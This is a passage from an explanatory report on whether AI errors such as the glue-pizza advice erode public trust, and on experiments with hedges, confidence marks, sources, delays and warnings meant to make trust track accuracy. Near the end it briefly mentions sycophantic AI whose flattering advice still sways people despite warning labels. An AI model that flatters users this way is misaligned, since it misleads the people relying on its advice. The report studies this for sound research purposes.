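Ordinary users exposed the advice about glue because anyone could see it was absurd. Few people could have recognised a misleading range for a liver test, so it took journalists and health experts to expose it. The health errors may have done more harm, but these reports don't measure trust or use before and after the errors either, so any effect on trust is unknown.

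### Whether any of these cases was a collapse

None of the five cases is known to meet the standard for a collapse. Wikipedia's overall use clearly did not collapse, because its audience more than doubled in the year after the scandal, but use among existing readers might have. If a quarter of the people who visited in November 2005 had stopped, about 24.5 million other visitors would account for the total a year later. The other four cases lack suitable figures on trust or use. Apple's news summaries lost their audience when Apple suspended them, which doesn't show whether people had stopped trusting them.

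Growth in overall AI use can't fill this gap. In the survey by Simon and colleagues, the share of people who used an AI system each week rose from 18% to 34% in a year (PPC Land, 2025), so a collapse in overall use during that year is very unlikely. But total use could have kept growing even if one chatbot had lost most of its users to another.

There is better before-and-after evidence on trust for an older Google embarrassment. In 2005, President George W. Bush's official biography was the top result for "miserable failure" because of a prank. In Pew's surveys, the share of searchers who called search engines fair and unbiased was almost the same in 2012 as in 2004. The prank doesn't seem to have caused a lasting fall in trust, but surveys eight years apart would miss a fall that lasted only a year or two. The surveys also covered search engines in general, not Google alone.

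A company can face serious consequences even if its users don't leave. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). Wikipedia was not liable under American law for its biography of Seigenthaler.

### Why use can grow after a scandal

One explanation is that people give more weight to their own experience than to a famous mistake. This can be sensible, because a viral screenshot is a poor guide to how often a system fails. If Google showed 100 million summaries a day and only one in a million was absurd, people would still have 100 absurd ones to share every day. Someone who has read hundreds of summaries has better evidence of how common obvious errors are, although they may have missed many subtle ones.

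The journalist Katie Notopoulos made a pizza with glue in 2024 and ate it. By the end of 2025, she wrote in *Google AI Overviews had the last laugh this year* that the summaries had improved a lot and that she now used them "all the time" (Notopoulos, 2025). Her story is only one case, but it shows that experience can restore trust even in someone who knows a failure unusually well. It also shows that growing use doesn't necessarily mean people ignored the scandal, since the product may have improved.

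People may also keep using a source they trust less because they have no better alternative. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026) reports that 39% of people who use chatbots for news say AI is faster than other ways of getting it. AI Overviews require even less effort because they appear without anyone choosing them. If this explanation is right, trust could fall after a scandal while use stayed the same. The explanation fits ChatGPT less well, because a user who lost trust in it could easily switch to another chatbot.

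A third possibility is that people discount errors on subjects they don't ask about. Someone who uses AI Overviews for train times may not care if they give wrong answers about eating rocks. But in Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment, confident errors about one subject also reduced bets on another, by a little over half as much as on the same subject, so people probably discount such errors only partly. This explanation also implies that the wrong health advice should have reduced trust in Google more than the advice about rocks did, because many people look up medical questions. Google could test this by comparing how often people opened the sources for health answers before and after the *Guardian*'s report, although clicks could also rise because people were curious about the news.

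The evidence is too thin to rank the three explanations with much confidence. Experience is the most convincing reason for regular users to stay, since few of them will have come across the famous error. But it can't explain most of Wikipedia's growth, because at least 20 million of the site's visitors in November 2006 had not visited it in November 2005. Many of them probably had little experience of Wikipedia to weigh against the Seigenthaler scandal, and some may never have heard of it.

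## Tests of ways to make trust follow accuracy

A remedy can make people more or less trusting without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. To do that, it has to reduce acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. Researchers have tested several remedies, but only some experiments report the effects on right and wrong answers separately.

### The model's confidence and the reader's

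An LLM assigns a probability to the answer it picks, but chatbots don't normally show it. Steyvers and colleagues found that these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers did. The probabilities therefore contain useful information about the model's errors that is missing from its wording.

In a further experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the answers that 179 people read. The answers began "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers' confidence closely followed the wording, but it also rose with length. People who read long explanations were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (AUC 0.54) than those who read none (0.57).

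Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They used their existing ratings rather than a new trial, keeping only cases where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model gave a low probability. In those cases, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones than readers of the models' ordinary explanations. The researchers tuned the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence, which could have exaggerated the improvement, but they report that the result depended little on the exact settings.

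Matched wording did not help people answer the questions themselves, since knowing that an answer is doubtful helps little without a better one to replace it. On multiple-choice questions, people gave the same answer as the LLM 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the LLM on the same questions.

### Hedged answers

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on four of the eight questions. For two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal ("It's unclear, but…").

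| Type of AI answers | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
| First-person hedges on half | 90.2% | 52.2% | 38.0 points |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 88.7% | 59.9% | 28.8 points |

Hedging reduced acceptance of wrong answers without reducing acceptance of right ones. This is surprising because the researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong. They probably worked by prompting people to check other sources. In the group shown first-person hedges, people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Hedges might work better if they appeared when the model was less confident, because people would then do more of their checking on the answers most likely to be wrong.

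The split between right and wrong answers comes from an exploratory analysis of only four questions of each kind. The finding that first-person hedges raised the overall share of correct final answers from 64% to 73% is better supported. People without the AI did about as well, at 74%, but the AI in this test was wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with a more reliable AI, they would do better with the unhedged version than with no AI when its error rate was below about 25%. With first-person hedges, that threshold would rise to about 42%.

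### Marking doubtful claims

Colour can direct attention to a particular claim instead of the whole answer. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), 120 people used an AI search tool to compare pairs of cars by their ratio of cargo space to length. One group saw plain text. The other two saw a figure in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and one of these groups also saw the other figures in green.

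All three groups did about equally well on the first two comparisons, where the tool was mostly right. On the third, where its first answer was usually wrong, 26% of people with plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% who saw red marks and 58% who saw both colours. The marks prompted people to ask again. Among those whose first query asked for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 people with coloured text asked again, compared with 2 of 19 with plain text.

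These conditions were close to ideal. The researchers had given the tool the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the third comparison, so people who asked again could get the right figures. An ordinary chatbot may make an error with high confidence, or repeat it when asked again.

Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) tested more detailed marks in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*. Twelve people answered quiz questions about fictional company documents using AI summaries, some of which contained planted errors.

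| Marks on the AI's text | Quiz questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 78.1% |
| One colour for all suspect sentences | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours and written explanations | 86.9% |

The marks came from an AI detector that flagged all 104 faulty sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones. People did worse in an exploratory test that deliberately reversed the labels. Marks seem to help only to the extent that they point to real errors. Li and Aral's orange marks pointed to disputed claims, so there was some justification for the drop in trust they caused.

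A general statement of confidence seems less effective. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers. One reason may be that people interpret confidence figures differently. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), some people thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One participant took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

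Warren and colleagues also tested confidence and source indicators on 5,151 people. The indicators had a small effect on first impressions, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. That is reasonable, because a confidence label adds little once people know this. But everyday users often don't find out whether an answer was right, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that people adjusted their reliance to an AI's record only when they got that feedback.

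### Sources, contradictions and checking tools

References can help people tell right answers from wrong ones if they lead to accurate pages. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans eight yes-or-no questions each, along with answers from a fictional AI that was right half the time. They varied whether the answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

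| Format | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Without sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. When there was no explanation, sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

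People were best at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones when they saw sources alone, but adding an explanation would usually lead to more correct answers. With both, people were right 6.5 percentage points more often than with sources alone when the AI was right, and 8.7 points less often when it was wrong. At those rates, sources alone would lead to more correct answers only if the AI were wrong more than about 43% of the time.

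Most people (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, those who opened one still gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The difference may partly reflect who chose to click. The links were also real and mostly accurate, unlike some in Li and Aral's experiment, where references raised trust by about the same amount even when one of them was bad.

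Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting such contradictions automatically. However, the contradictions occurred naturally and only in wrong answers, so the experiment can't show how often highlighting them would make people reject right answers.

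*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three ways to check AI answers drawn from a document: reading the whole document, reading passages found by keyword search, or reading an explanation written by an LLM. The passages and the explanations both saved time, but the explanations made people rely more on the answers and notice fewer wrong ones. The passages were a good compromise for simple checks, though reading the whole document may be more accurate for complex ones.

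### Making people think before they see the answer

Another approach is to make people form their own view first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, ask for the suggestion or wait 30 seconds for it.

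The paper pools the three designs that delayed the AI's suggestion and found no significant differences between them, so its results don't isolate the effect of answering first. When the AI was wrong, these designs reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, but stayed below the 49% among people with no AI.

Across all questions, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with a delay and 56% without one. These averages imply that acceptance of right suggestions fell from about 72% to 67%. The gap between how often people accepted right and wrong suggestions therefore grew from about 8 points to 19, but accuracy barely improved because three-quarters of the suggestions were right. The same delay would help more if the AI were wrong more often, and could lower accuracy if it were wrong less often.

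According to the paper, delays could widen the gap between people who enjoy mental effort and those who don't. On the full task, which required finding the ingredient to remove and choosing the best replacement, only people who enjoy mental effort clearly improved when the AI was wrong. But both groups got much better at finding the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% for people who enjoy mental effort and from 9% to 26% for the rest.

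### Three remedies in one experiment

Experiments are hard to compare when their questions and AI systems differ. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) randomly assigned 400 people to see plain advice from GPT-4o or one of three altered versions. One version added a standing reminder to verify the advice, one highlighted words to which the model gave low probability, and one gave the reasoning but left people to work out the answer. Everyone answered before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. The table covers law-school reasoning questions on which the advice differed from the person's first answer.

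| Version | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

The simplest remedy did best, and it was the only one that produced a statistically significant improvement in the ratio of right to wrong advice people followed. The evidence is not strong, because the researchers made many comparisons and no version clearly changed how many questions people finally got right. The highlighted words may also have been a poor guide to errors. An LLM can give a word a low probability because the sentence could be phrased in other ways, even when the model has little uncertainty about the fact.

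The reminder's advantage did not carry over to a second task, guessing how many chickpeas or jelly beans were in a jar, and none of the remedies clearly improved discrimination between helpful and unhelpful advice. Leaving out the final figure made people use both kinds of advice less. The share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%.

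### How a warning can leave users worse off

The user in the earlier example accepts 76 of a chatbot's 80 right answers and 16 of its 20 wrong ones, and replaces each rejected answer with a guess or another source's answer. Suppose a warning lowers acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 20 percentage points.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 | 60 |
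| Wrong answers accepted | 16 | 12 |
| Answers rejected | 8 | 28 |
| Discrimination | 15 points | 15 points |
| Correct in the end, if half the replacements are right | 80 | 74 |
| Correct in the end, if 95% of the replacements are right | 83.6 | 86.6 |

After the warning, the user accepts four fewer wrong answers but gets six more questions wrong overall. A survey could miss this harm because the user's trust may have moved closer to the chatbot's accuracy. If the share of answers accepted reflects trust, the user's trust was 12 points above the chatbot's accuracy before the warning and is 8 points below it afterwards.

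The warning helps only if the user has another source that is right more than 80% of the time, because 16 of the 20 newly rejected answers were right. With a source that is right 95% of the time, the user gains three correct answers by looking up 20 more questions. This is worthwhile for questions about medicines or voting deadlines, but probably not for film trivia.

People may also ignore general warnings. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found AI disclaimers ineffective, but its 52 respondents were mostly young and highly educated. It also relied on their own ratings and didn't measure whether they had read the disclaimer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* points out that people may learn to ignore a reminder that appears under every answer, so the reminder's effect on two reasoning questions may not last. Wikipedia's warning notices avoid part of this problem because they appear only on articles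 with a reported fault.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that detailed warning labels about flattery changed how people saw the AI, but no label made them less susceptible to its advice. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted advice less when told it came from an AI, but were influenced by it just as much.

### Training and published accuracy figures

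Training might help people when no warning appears. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people learned about AI by playing the part of an LLM in training. They scored 55.2 on a measure of AI literacy, compared with 51.4 for a control group of 133. Trust fell by similar amounts in both groups, perhaps because both had learned about AI's limitations. Higher literacy scores and lower trust don't show that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

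*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a brief workshop improved how middle-school students managed their use of an LLM during a science task. The 76 students who attended and the 40 who didn't were in different classes, chosen by timetable, so other differences between the classes could explain part of the result.

Published accuracy figures could correct people's general expectations, but people can't tell from a single figure which answers are wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were told that an AI was about 76% accurate got 49.8% of questions right after seeing its answers. If the AI was as accurate as usual on those questions, they would have done much better by copying it. Explanations didn't help, though people became more confident. The published statistics imply a sample of only about 27 people.

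Accuracy figures for each topic could be more useful. Suppose a chatbot gets 48 out of 50 cooking questions right but only 32 out of 50 voting questions. Someone who knows this could accept all the cooking answers and look up all the voting ones. They would accept 60% of the right answers and only 10% of the wrong ones, a discrimination of 50 points, even if they couldn't judge any of the answers themselves. The figures would have to cover the kinds of questions people actually ask, and someone would have to update them whenever the model changed.

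There is little direct evidence that the public would use such figures. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites earlier work in which "model facts" labels improved calibration among clinicians, who may have more reason to read them than people asking a chatbot everyday questions.

### Effort, dislike and what developers gain

Many of these remedies reduce the time that AI saves. In another experiment in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, people took an average of 1.6 minutes per car comparison with AI search and 3.4 minutes with an ordinary search engine. On the comparison that the AI tended to get wrong, 47% of AI users chose the right car, compared with 93% of search engine users. Yet people rated the two tools as equally reliable and enjoyed the AI much more.

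Opening sources also takes time. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people spent about a minute longer on questions when they clicked a source. If clicking caused the whole difference in accuracy, and the AI were wrong 10% of the time, each extra correct answer would take about 14 minutes of checking. Flagging the doubtful answers could save much of that time.

People also tend to dislike the designs that protect them. In *To Trust or to Think*, people dealt best with wrong suggestions with the designs they liked and trusted least. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, people given highlighted advice rated it as less accurate and less helpful than people given plain advice rated theirs. In Kamei and colleagues' experiment, people ranked the more detailed displays as more useful, including the written explanations that brought no measurable gain. A developer who chose features by asking users what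 they liked could therefore reject useful ones and keep some that don't help.

Developers have the clearest incentive to add sources, because sources made people more confident and raised their ratings of the AI's justifications. But sources raised those ratings even when the answer was wrong, so a company could benefit from adding links without checking that they support the answer. A standing disclaimer takes little effort to add and may protect a company from blame. Matching the wording to the model's confidence takes more computation, since Steyvers and colleagues' method requires prompting the model twice, and it would make some answers sound less impressive.

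Hedging could also make a company lose users. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, first-person hedges lowered people's willingness to use the AI from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. Impersonal hedges did not lower it, but they stopped people from accepting wrong answers only about half as often as first-person hedges did.
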